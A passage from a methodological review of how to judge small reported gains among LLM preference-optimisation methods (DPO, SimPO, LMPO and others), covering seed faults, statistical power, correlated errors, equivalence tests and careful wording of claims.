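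Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO, but the sweep is too small to support that. Li states that five seeds gave 80% power to detect a difference of one point, which doesn't fit DPO's reported deviation of 2.3 points. If both methods varied that much, five runs each would give 80% power only for a true difference of about 4.6 points at the usual significance threshold and 7.8 at the corrected one. A loss function that really was 4.1 points better than DPO would fail the corrected test about four times in five. None of the 19 variants significantly beat DPO, but several could still be a few points better.

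The t-tests also cover only the variation between seeds. With 1,319 problems and accuracy near 50%, the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. That hardly matters for SimPO's deficit, but it adds to the doubt about ORPO's lead.

### The fault that made different seeds identical

Li discovered after the experiments that changing the seed had often changed nothing. The training code used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data and divides them among processors. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code never set it. All the runs of a given loss therefore saw the pairs in the same order. They also started from the same checkpoint, so they produced identical models. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% under three different seeds.

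After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. KTO, the only one not yet introduced, learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Method | Before the fix | Three runs after the fix | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 | 0.7 |
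| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 | 2.2 |

These standard deviations use a divisor of n − 1, where n is the number of runs, as does *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026). Li divides by n, which makes a standard deviation from three runs 18% smaller.

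The fault is hard to reconcile with the results of the sweep of 20 losses. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 ended with identical loss values under all five seeds, while the other eight varied. Yet the results list a non-zero deviation for every loss, including 2.3 points for DPO. Identical models with greedy decoding should give identical answers and therefore identical scores. Small numerical differences during evaluation or a mix of runs from different versions of the code might explain some of the spread, but Li doesn't say. Until someone explains the deviations, the p-values for at least 12 of the losses, possibly including ORPO's 0.013, have an uncertain basis.

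The reruns are better evidence, though they cover fewer methods. SimPO still trails DPO by 10.4 points. However, every IPO run beat every DPO run, by 3.2 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point. Both DPO and SimPO scored higher before the fix than in any of the three later runs. If nothing but the data order changed, the old order happened to raise both scores, SimPO's more than DPO's.

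### SimPO's settings and its lead at 7 billion parameters

SimPO's 11.5-point deficit probably reflects its settings more than its loss function. Li reports using each method's published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues got good results with β values of 2.0 to 2.5, which are at least 20 times higher.

The low β increases the lead a preferred response needs to reach the target margin. With these settings, its average log-probability per token must be 0.5/0.1 = 5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its tokens e⁵, or about 150, times as probable on average. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the required lead is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.6. In Li's runs, almost no pair could have reached the target, so the loss would have kept widening the gap in nearly every pair, including those the model already ranked correctly.

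With the same settings, SimPO scored highest on the 7-billion-parameter model, at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Li interprets this as a reversal caused by scale. Li used LoRA for the largest model, but LoRA is probably not the cause, because its results differed little from those of full fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters.

The reversal depends partly on how the evaluation code finds the answer. The 85.8% comes from strict matching, which accepts an answer only in a set format. With a more flexible search for the final number, SimPO scored 81.0% and DPO 85.0%, so SimPO goes from leading by two points to trailing by four. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal.

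All the 7-billion-parameter scores also predate the fix. Li trained with two seeds at that size, but the fault made both produce the same model, so each score effectively comes from a single run and the reported deviation is 0.0. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with different data orders scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap twice as large as SimPO's lead at 7 billion.

The study is also limited because Li worked alone, used one model family and tested mostly mathematics. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five of the methods were within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. If the gap between methods can shrink that much from one mathematics test to another, neither result is a good guide to AlpacaEval. The use of many seeds, shared code and a correction for multiple tests does carry over, as does the warning about the sampler.

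### Training seeds and sampling seeds

"Results over five seeds" can describe five trained models or one model sampled five times, and papers don't always specify which. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) introduces CU-DPO, which replaces DPO's yes-or-no preferences with graded scores. The paper describes its primary results as the mean and standard deviation of three independent runs with different random seeds, which most naturally means three trained models per method. But its main results tables give single numbers without standard deviations. In one table, CU-DPO's win rate is 58.9% and DPO's is 56.4%, and readers can't tell from the table whether that 2.5-point difference is large compared with the spread between runs.

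*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RePO and tests its statistical reliability with five seeds. The seeds change only how the finished models sample their answers to mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.7. On GSM8K, the smaller RePO model scored 79.3% and the DPO model 76.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Random sampling alone could produce up to about 1.2 points of spread at that accuracy, so 0.9 is unsurprising and does not measure variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues correctly describe the test as covering variability from sampling.

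Their chat results don't have even that check. Each comes from one model and one set of greedy answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the smaller RePO model had a length-controlled win rate of 36.6%, against 34.7% for KTO and 23.9% for DPO. Only unusually large variation between runs could explain the 12.7-point gain over DPO, but the 1.9-point gain over KTO could easily reverse with another seed. KTO also scored higher on Arena-Hard, by 30.4% to 27.1%.

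Another common substitute is AlpacaEval's own standard error, which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) presents as evidence that its results are robust. Like the values in SimPO's "STD" column, it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) separates variation in the judge's evaluations from variation between training runs. The researchers first had the judge evaluate the same models three times, then retrained the models with three seeds. Only the retraining shows what another training run might have produced.

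### How little three runs settle

In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab (2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*) used DPO to train some models on prompts about which several judges disagreed and others on random prompts. A separate reward model scored the models' answers to 120 test prompts. The advantage of training on the disagreement prompts varied across three training seeds, at +0.035, +0.033 and +0.002.

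All three are positive, and the mean of 0.023 is 2.2 times its standard error of 0.011. With many runs, that would be barely significant. With three, the standard error is so uncertain that a 95% interval must extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so it includes both no effect and an effect three times the estimate.

An exact test gives the same answer without assuming a normal distribution. If the two ways of choosing prompts were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Three differences have eight possible combinations of signs, and two of these (all positive and all negative) are as extreme as the observed result. The p-value is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, the lowest possible with three differences, however large they are. Each extra pair of runs halves this minimum, so it is 0.06 with five pairs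 and 0.03 with six, and the test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at 0.05.

Counting every prompt as a separate observation doesn't make up for having too few training runs. Afrin and Shihab point out that the 120 prompts are repeated measurements of the same trained models, not independent repetitions of the training. They add that to show the two methods are equivalent, the whole interval would have to fall within a range of differences that the researchers had declared too small to matter.

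Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points from three runs is compatible with a true value between 0.8 and 9.4 points. With five runs, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 4.3, and with ten, to between 1.0 and 2.7.

A few runs can be enough when the effect is large. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to improve a model that describes another model's internal states in words, and compared scores before and after DPO under five seeds. The main score rose by 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across the seeds. However, a gain over the starting model is usually easier to detect than a difference between two offline methods.

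### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs should follow from the smallest gain worth detecting, which researchers should fix before they see any final scores. Rearranging the error formula for two methods with the same run deviation τ and a target gain δ gives

$$K=\frac{2\tau^2}{(\delta/2.8)^2-\text{SE}_{\text{prompt}}^2}$$

With τ at 1.5 and a prompt error of 1.4, detecting a six-point gain with 80% power takes two runs per method, a five-point gain takes four, and a 4.4-point gain takes nine. Below 3.9 points, the formula's denominator is negative, so no number of runs is enough and the comparison needs more prompts or more sampled answers. These minimums assume that τ is known, and researchers who have to estimate it from the same few runs need more.

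Five runs per method is a reasonable default for testing a claimed gain of about five points. Comparing DPO, LN-DPO, SimPO and a new method then takes 20 runs, about a fifth of the 96 in the tuning protocol. For a smaller claimed gain, a pilot of five DPO runs gives a first estimate of τ.

Runs can be paired by seed if every method uses the same set of seeds and so sees the preference pairs in the same order. Pairing reduces the error only if an order that suits one method tends to suit the other. In Li's reruns, it would have reduced the error for IPO against DPO and increased it for SimPO against DPO, though three seeds are too few to show a pattern. Evaluators should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards is another way to pick the better p-value.

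To calculate the error from real results, we first average each method's preferences over its K runs for every prompt and compute the paired prompt error from those averages. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared prompt error and, for each method, the squared run deviation divided by K. This slightly overestimates the error because it counts a little decoding noise twice. For length-controlled scores, the regression should be fitted separately for each run, and the bootstrap should keep all the runs' results for a prompt together.

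Before starting the full set of runs, it's worth checking that the seed works by comparing two short runs with different seeds. The comparison covers the identifiers of the first hundred training pairs and the losses after a few steps. If both match exactly, the seed isn't reaching the data sampler. A second test runs the same seed twice. Any difference between those two runs comes from the hardware or the numerical software, and fixing the seed can't remove it. A reported deviation of exactly zero over several training seeds is a reason to suspect a fault.

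The seeds should also vary every training stage that the claim covers. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* varied the seed of only the last stage, from one shared starting point, and noted that the resulting spread doesn't describe the full pipeline. Starting DPO and SimPO from the same supervised model is sensible for comparing their losses, but the result applies only to that model. A claim about the whole recipe also requires several supervised models.

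A paper should report each run's score and seed, along with the mean and the standard deviation computed with n − 1. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, reporting only the best of five runs overstates the method's mean score by about 1.7 points on average. The paper should also include failed runs, because a method that collapses once in five attempts is worse for users than the average of the other four suggests.

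## Interpreting a small reported gain over DPO or SimPO

Few papers train each method five times or publish per-prompt verdicts, so a reader usually has only a results table, an appendix, and a claim that a new method beats DPO or SimPO by a few points. A reader who knows what to look for can often judge the claim from the table and appendix.

### Six checks on a results table

1. Find the strongest existing method in the table and measure the gain from its score. Kim and colleagues' RePO, for example, was far ahead of DPO in length-controlled win rate (LC) but only just ahead of KTO. The smaller gain is the one that counts as progress. If the table leaves out LN-DPO, believe at most that the whole recipe beats DPO.

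2. Find out whether the researchers reran the comparison method or copied its score from an earlier paper. A copied score brings in differences in software, decoding and judging, so a gain of two or three points over it is weak evidence. If they reran the method and it scored below its published figure, work out the gain from both scores. Confidence should rise only if the new method beats both.

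3. Compare the raw win rate, the LC and the mean answer length. Confidence should rise if the two win rates agree. A gain in LC alone supports a claim about answers of equal length, while a raw gain that comes with much longer answers may be length bias.

4. Look for a standard error on the difference between the methods. Most papers give errors only for single scores, if at all. With errors of about 1.4 points per score, the thresholds for significance are 3.9 points unpaired and 2.7 paired with a correlation of 0.5. Between those values, only the per-prompt results can settle the question.

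5. Count the training runs, the configurations and the tests. With one run per method, even a significant gain is a fact about two particular models. Confidence should fall further if the researchers searched many settings on the benchmark's own prompts, or picked their headline from many comparisons.

6. Look for losses elsewhere, especially in mathematics. A loss doesn't make the gain false, but it may mean that the method exchanged one ability for another.

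### LMPO and the score it had to beat

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, introduced LMPO, a variant of SimPO. (Gengxu Li is a different researcher from the Lis behind Arena-Hard and OXRL.) With SimPO's reward s_θ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)-\log h-\lambda\,\bar m\big)\right]$$

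The constant log h has the same effect as SimPO's γ. LMPO adds a term m̄ that varies from pair to pair. It is largest when the model gives the preferred response a low probability per token, and a running average keeps it on a stable scale. The weight λ controls its influence, and LMPO is identical to SimPO when λ is zero.

Li, Xia and colleagues copied most of their comparison scores from Meng and colleagues. For SimPO, they retrained the two Mistral models and retested the released Llama 3 models, because other researchers had complained that they couldn't reproduce the published results.

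| Set-up | SimPO LC, published | SimPO LC, rerun | LMPO LC | Raw win rate, SimPO rerun → LMPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO rerun → LMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 17.7 | 20.9 | 16.5 → 14.9 | 14.3 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 31.7 → 28.0 | 22.3 → 23.5 |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 20.0 → 17.7 | 26.9 → 30.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 39.0 → 39.0 | 33.8 → 34.3 |

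LMPO's largest gain in length-controlled (LC) win rate is 3.2 points, on Mistral-Base, but only over the rerun of SimPO. SimPO's published LC win rate is higher than LMPO's in all four set-ups. On Mistral-Base, the raw win rate also fell by 1.6 points while the answers became 25% shorter, so the gain comes entirely from the length correction.

It also depends on λ. The researchers tried three values on AlpacaEval 2 itself:

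| λ | LC | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 1,751 |
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 1,726 |
| 1.0 | 20.9 | 14.9 | 1,351 |

The LMPO paper used a weight of 1.0 for Mistral-Base and 0.2 for the other three set-ups. With 0.2, LMPO would have trailed the SimPO rerun here too. At 0.05, LMPO is almost the same method as SimPO, yet it scored 1.6 LC points lower. Unless the SimPO rerun used quite different settings, chance in training and decoding probably accounts for much of that difference, which is half the size of the headline gain.

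LMPO's result looks better on Arena-Hard. On Llama-3-Base it scored 30.1% (95% interval 27.7 to 32.4), against 26.9% for SimPO (25.1 to 28.7). Those intervals give an unpaired z of 2.1. The earlier calculations for Arena-Hard suggest that the standard error for 500 plain wins and losses is more realistic, and with that error z is only 1.1. The released SimPO model scored 23.4% when Meng and colleagues tested it, so its score differed by 3.5 points between two tests of the same model, which is more than LMPO's 3.2-point gain. LMPO's answers were also 27% longer than SimPO's by token count. Li, Xia and colleagues attribute the high count to a tokenizer fault, but Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length by default, so the extra length needs a better explanation before anyone relies on this gain.

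The copied scores also contain mistakes. In the GSM8K results for Mistral-Instruct, the DPO row lists 35.3%, which is the score Meng and colleagues published for SimPO, instead of DPO's 40.3%. LMPO's 34.0% therefore looks about one point worse than DPO when it is six points worse. On Llama-3-Instruct, LMPO scored 43.4% on GSM8K, against 50.2% for SimPO and 68.7% for the starting model. LMPO's loss to SimPO is 3.5 standard errors, which makes it clearer than any of LMPO's gains.

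The data fit LMPO's limitations section better than its abstract. The abstract claims that LMPO outperforms existing approaches, but the limitations section acknowledges that it doesn't beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and does poorly on GSM8K. LMPO's most credible benefit is shorter answers at a similar length-controlled win rate, though its raw win rate was lower in three of the four set-ups.

### Preference variance and many small gains

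In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and changed the training data. For each prompt, they sampled five responses and used a reward model to estimate p̂_ij, the probability that response i beats response j. The prompt's preference variance is the average of (p̂_ij − ½)² over all pairs. It is zero if the reward model rates all the responses equally and 0.25 if every estimated probability is 0 or 1.

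They prove that a prompt with low preference variance can't produce a large DPO update. The proof sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts produce better models. To test that, they trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance and on a random half, using two values of DPO's β. The gains of the high-variance half over the random half were as follows:

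| Model and data | LC, β = 0.1 / 0.01 | Raw win rate, β = 0.1 / 0.01 | Arena-Hard, β = 0.1 / 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 1.3 / 2.8 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 1.2 / 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 2.6 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.2 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 2.5 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 3.4 / 1.5 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 2.4 / 2.4 |

Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at between 1 and 2 points. If it is 1.4 points and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5, the threshold for a paired comparison is 2.7 points. Only two of the eight length-controlled gains pass that threshold, and none passes the threshold for an unpaired comparison. Guo and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

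The matching Arena-Hard gains in the last row are suspicious. The high-variance, random and low-variance halves scored 20.4%, 18.0% and 16.7% respectively with both values of β. Separately trained models are unlikely to match to one decimal place on all three scores, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error.

Guo and colleagues report that a model trained on the top tenth of the prompts reached a raw win rate of 37.0%, which they call "significantly higher" than the 36.5% that the full-data model reached at its best checkpoint. The error on this half-point gain is at least twice the gain itself. Choosing the best checkpoint did favour the full-data model, and the LC gain was larger, at 1.8 points, but neither gain is significant under the same assumptions.

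They also compared their rule with a stronger alternative, which keeps the prompts with the largest difference in reward between two responses. Preference variance scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 LC points. But their results don't support the claim that its advantage widens with a weaker reward model. On one dataset, its advantage in raw win rate fell from 2.0 points with the largest reward model to 1.0 with the smallest, and on the other it hardly changed.

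### A gain that holds up

RainbowPO's lead over DPO, 8.0 points in length-controlled win rate after three epochs, is much stronger evidence, although the paper dates from 2024. Zhao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, from the same starting model and on the same data, and gave DPO extra tuning.

RainbowPO also led on the other measurements. Its raw win rate was 4.0 points higher, and its answers were 18% shorter. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it led by 3.8 LC points and 1.5 raw points. After one epoch, it led DPO by 10.1 LC points and 5.2 raw points.

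The raw win rates each have a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the LC errors are similar, the 8.0-point gain has an unpaired z of 3.8. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the gain would stay significant even if each method's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training runs. Their repeated tuning on AlpacaEval 2 may have inflated the gain by two or three points, which would still leave a gain of about five points.

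The same results don't show that RainbowPO beats SimPO, because even the three-epoch lead has an unpaired z of only 1.6. Zhao and colleagues tested only on AlpacaEval 2 with one starting model, so the study also doesn't show whether RainbowPO worsens performance in mathematics or does as well on Arena-Hard.

The LMPO experiments also give some support to SimPO's lead over DPO on the Mistral models. Li, Xia and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had no incentive to overstate SimPO's results. Their retrained SimPO models still beat the published DPO scores by 4.0 and 6.8 points in raw win rate, and by 3.9 and 6.0 points on Arena-Hard. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 2.6 and 2.9 points, about half of what Meng and colleagues had found. But because they reused the published DPO scores instead of retraining DPO, their results can't rule out that DPO was poorly tuned.

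| Claimed gain | Comparison score → new score | Gain | Reported error | Training runs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMPO over SimPO, Mistral-Base, LC | 17.7 → 20.9 (published SimPO: 21.5) | 3.2 (−0.6) | 1.1 for LMPO's raw win rate | no repeats reported | GPT-4 Turbo |
| LMPO over SimPO, Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | 26.9 → 30.1 (published SimPO: 23.4) | 3.2 (6.7) | 95% interval for each score | no repeats reported | GPT-4 Turbo |
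| High-variance over random prompts, Llama and Chatbot Arena, LC | 33.6 → 36.2 | 2.6 | "between 1% and 2%" per score | no repeats reported | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Top tenth of prompts over all data, raw win rate | 36.5 → 37.0 | 0.5 | "between 1% and 2%" per score | no repeats reported | GPT-4 Turbo |
| RainbowPO over SimPO, three epochs, LC | 48.4 → 51.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 per raw win rate | no repeats reported | GPT-4 Turbo; Llama 3 70B |
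| RainbowPO over DPO, three epochs, LC | 43.7 → 51.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 per raw win rate | no repeats reported | GPT-4 Turbo; Llama 3 70B |

None of these papers gives an error for the difference itself.

### The Gemma 2 case and its human votes

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with DPO and with SimPO and reported the strongest results in their paper.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 LC | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
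|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 |
| SimPO, learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 58.3 | 88.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁷ (released) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 |

SimPO's best model led DPO by 4.6 LC points but by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard, where the other two SimPO models scored below DPO. The LC lead is fairly robust to the learning rate, since even the lowest SimPO score is 3.2 points above DPO's. But the table has three SimPO models and only one DPO model, so we don't know what two more DPO models would have scored.

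The table also leaves out DPO's raw win rate and answer length. Those figures matter because Meng and colleagues labelled the preference pairs with ArmoRM, as they did in their second Llama-3-Instruct experiment. In that experiment, SimPO led by 5.5 LC points while the raw win rates were equal. The Gemma lead could also come from the length adjustment rather than from a higher raw win rate.

With a standard error of 1.4 points per score, the 4.6-point gain has an unpaired z of 2.3. If the comparison is paired by prompt but also accounts for runs varying by 1.5 points, z falls to about 1.8. The 0.2-point gain on Arena-Hard doesn't contradict the larger gain, because with 500 prompts even a paired confidence interval runs from about −4 to 4.5 points, which allows for a modest advantage for either method.

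Meng and colleagues mention submitting only the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena and give no rank there for the DPO model, so the human votes there can't be used to compare the two. The SimPO model ranked 25th, up from 36th for its starting model. A DPO model might have climbed about as far, since DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 18.1 points and SimPO raised it by 18.3.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, LC scores of 72.4% for SimPO and 67.8% for DPO imply that SimPO would beat DPO head to head about 55% of the time. A direct human comparison would have needed only about 800 decisive votes to detect that preference with 80% power. If the true preference were 52%, it would have needed about 4,900.

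### Whether consistent small gains add up

Researchers often defend a small gain by pointing out that it has the same direction in every set-up, even if no single result is significant. This argument can be sound. Suppose a method gains 2 points in each of four set-ups, each with a standard error of 1.4. Each gain has a z of only 1.4, but if the four errors are independent, the average gain has a standard error of 0.7 and a z of 2.9, which is strong evidence.

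That calculation is valid only if every set-up uses new training runs, the researchers fixed the settings before seeing any scores, and the errors are uncorrelated across set-ups. In practice, the set-ups usually share the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the judge and much of the training data. If models trained with a method tend to write in a style that suits a few dozen of those prompts, the reported gain will be too high in every set-up.

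Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula to show why averaging several judges doesn't remove the errors they share. The same formula applies to gains from J set-ups. If each gain has an error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}}=s\sqrt{\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}}$$

The preference-variance results show how much depends on ρ. The high-variance half had the higher LC in all four set-ups at both values of β. The average gain was 1.9 points at β = 0.1 and 1.7 points over all eight results. With s at 1.4, the errors of these averages are:

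| Correlation between errors | Four results: error | Four results: z | Eight results: error | Eight results: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2.7 | 0.49 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.6 |

The evidence is convincing if the errors are independent, and doubling the number of results strengthens it. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, eight results carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the average gain isn't significant.

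Counting how many gains are positive gives the same range of answers. Eight positive gains out of eight have a two-sided p-value of 0.008 if the eight results are independent. If changing β on the same data doesn't count as a new test, there are only four results, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.125.

A reader can also test consistency by looking for a pattern that chance wouldn't easily produce. If preference variance matters, the random half should score between the high-variance and low-variance halves. On LC, it did in all four set-ups at β = 0.1, but in only one of four at β = 0.01. The high-variance half beat the low-variance half on LC in every comparison, including on two further datasets. A real difference between those two halves is therefore quite plausible, but the size of the advantage over random selection remains uncertain.

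Consistent gains across set-ups can be worthless as evidence if a team chooses which results to report. Suppose a method has no effect and a team tries it in eight independent set-ups. The team has a 64% chance of seeing at least four gains. If it publishes only four of those, readers see four gains out of four. Readers can rule this out only if the team lists every set-up it tried.

Researchers can account for shared prompts by resampling them once in each bootstrap round and recalculating all the gains from that sample. This doesn't remove a judge preference that affects every set-up. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so detecting it takes an outside measure, such as human votes or answers that a program can check.

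### No detectable difference and equivalence

To show that two methods are equally good, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an advantage that large and one to rule out a disadvantage that large. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the range of differences too small to matter.

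Suppose that differences under two points don't matter. Four invented results show how the two questions come apart:

| Gain | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | −2.1 to 2.5 | no | not shown |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 to 1.2 | no | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 2.5 | yes | not shown |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1.8 | yes | yes |

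A typical comparison on AlpacaEval 2 resembles the top row. LMPO and SimPO differed by 0.2 LC points on Llama-3-Instruct, but either method could actually be two points better. In the bottom row, the methods differ, but by too little to matter.

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes many prompts and training runs. If the methods really are equal, an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than two points requires a standard error of 0.68 points. Reducing the prompt error alone from 1.4 points to that level takes about 3,400 prompts. If results also vary by 1.5 points between training runs, one workable design uses 6,300 prompts and 21 runs of each method.

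Guo and colleagues' claim about training on a tenth of the data would be more useful as a claim that the model isn't much worse, because saving 90% of the labelling cost is valuable even if the model is no better. The half-point gain in raw win rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, which gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of −1.8. The loss from using less data is therefore probably under two points for these two trained models. Allowing for a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs lowers the limit to −3.7, and repeated runs would be needed to raise it.

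### Wording a claim to fit the data

The table below shows invented results for a new method, M. The researchers tried 24 configurations of each method, chose the settings on separate prompts, and then trained each method five times. The LC column gives the mean across the runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The paired prompt error is 1.4 points.

| Method | LC | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | M's LC gain (95% interval) |
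|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 25.1 | 1,900 | 22.0 | 77.0 | – |
| DPO | 40.1 (1.4) | 38.6 | 1,900 | 32.4 | 75.9 | 4.9 (1.6 to 8.2) |
| LN-DPO | 42.6 (1.3) | 39.8 | 1,810 | 33.0 | 76.3 | 2.4 (−0.8 to 5.6) |
| SimPO | 43.2 (1.6) | 40.3 | 1,790 | 33.5 | 75.1 | 1.8 (−1.6 to 5.2) |
| M | 45.0 (1.5) | 41.5 | 1,800 | 34.1 | 75.4 | – |

M's gain over DPO has a p-value of 0.003, which also passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. Many papers would summarise this table as "M consistently outperforms DPO and SimPO". The data allow less than that:

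| Tempting sentence | Problem | Sentence that the data support |
|---|---|---|
| "M outperforms DPO." | It names no measure, model or error. | "On this starting model, M's mean LC over five runs was 4.9 points above DPO's (95% interval 1.6 to 8.2)." |
| "M outperforms SimPO." | The interval includes zero. | "M scored 1.8 LC points above SimPO, but the difference could be due to chance (−1.6 to 5.2)." |
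| "M performs on a par with SimPO." | The interval also includes differences of up to five points. | "The experiment was too small to show whether M and SimPO differ by an amount that matters." |
| "M's new loss term improves alignment." | LN-DPO lacks the new term, and the gain over it isn't significant. | "We could not separate the effect of the new term from that of length normalisation." |
| "Users prefer M's answers." | A judge model made every comparison. | "GPT-4 Turbo preferred M's answers to DPO's after a correction for length." |
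| "M preserves mathematical ability." | M scored 1.6 points below the starting model. | "M's GSM8K score was 1.6 points below the starting model's and 0.5 below DPO's." |

An abstract has room for only one or two of these sentences. It should include the comparison with SimPO as well as the one with DPO, because SimPO is the strongest existing method in the table.
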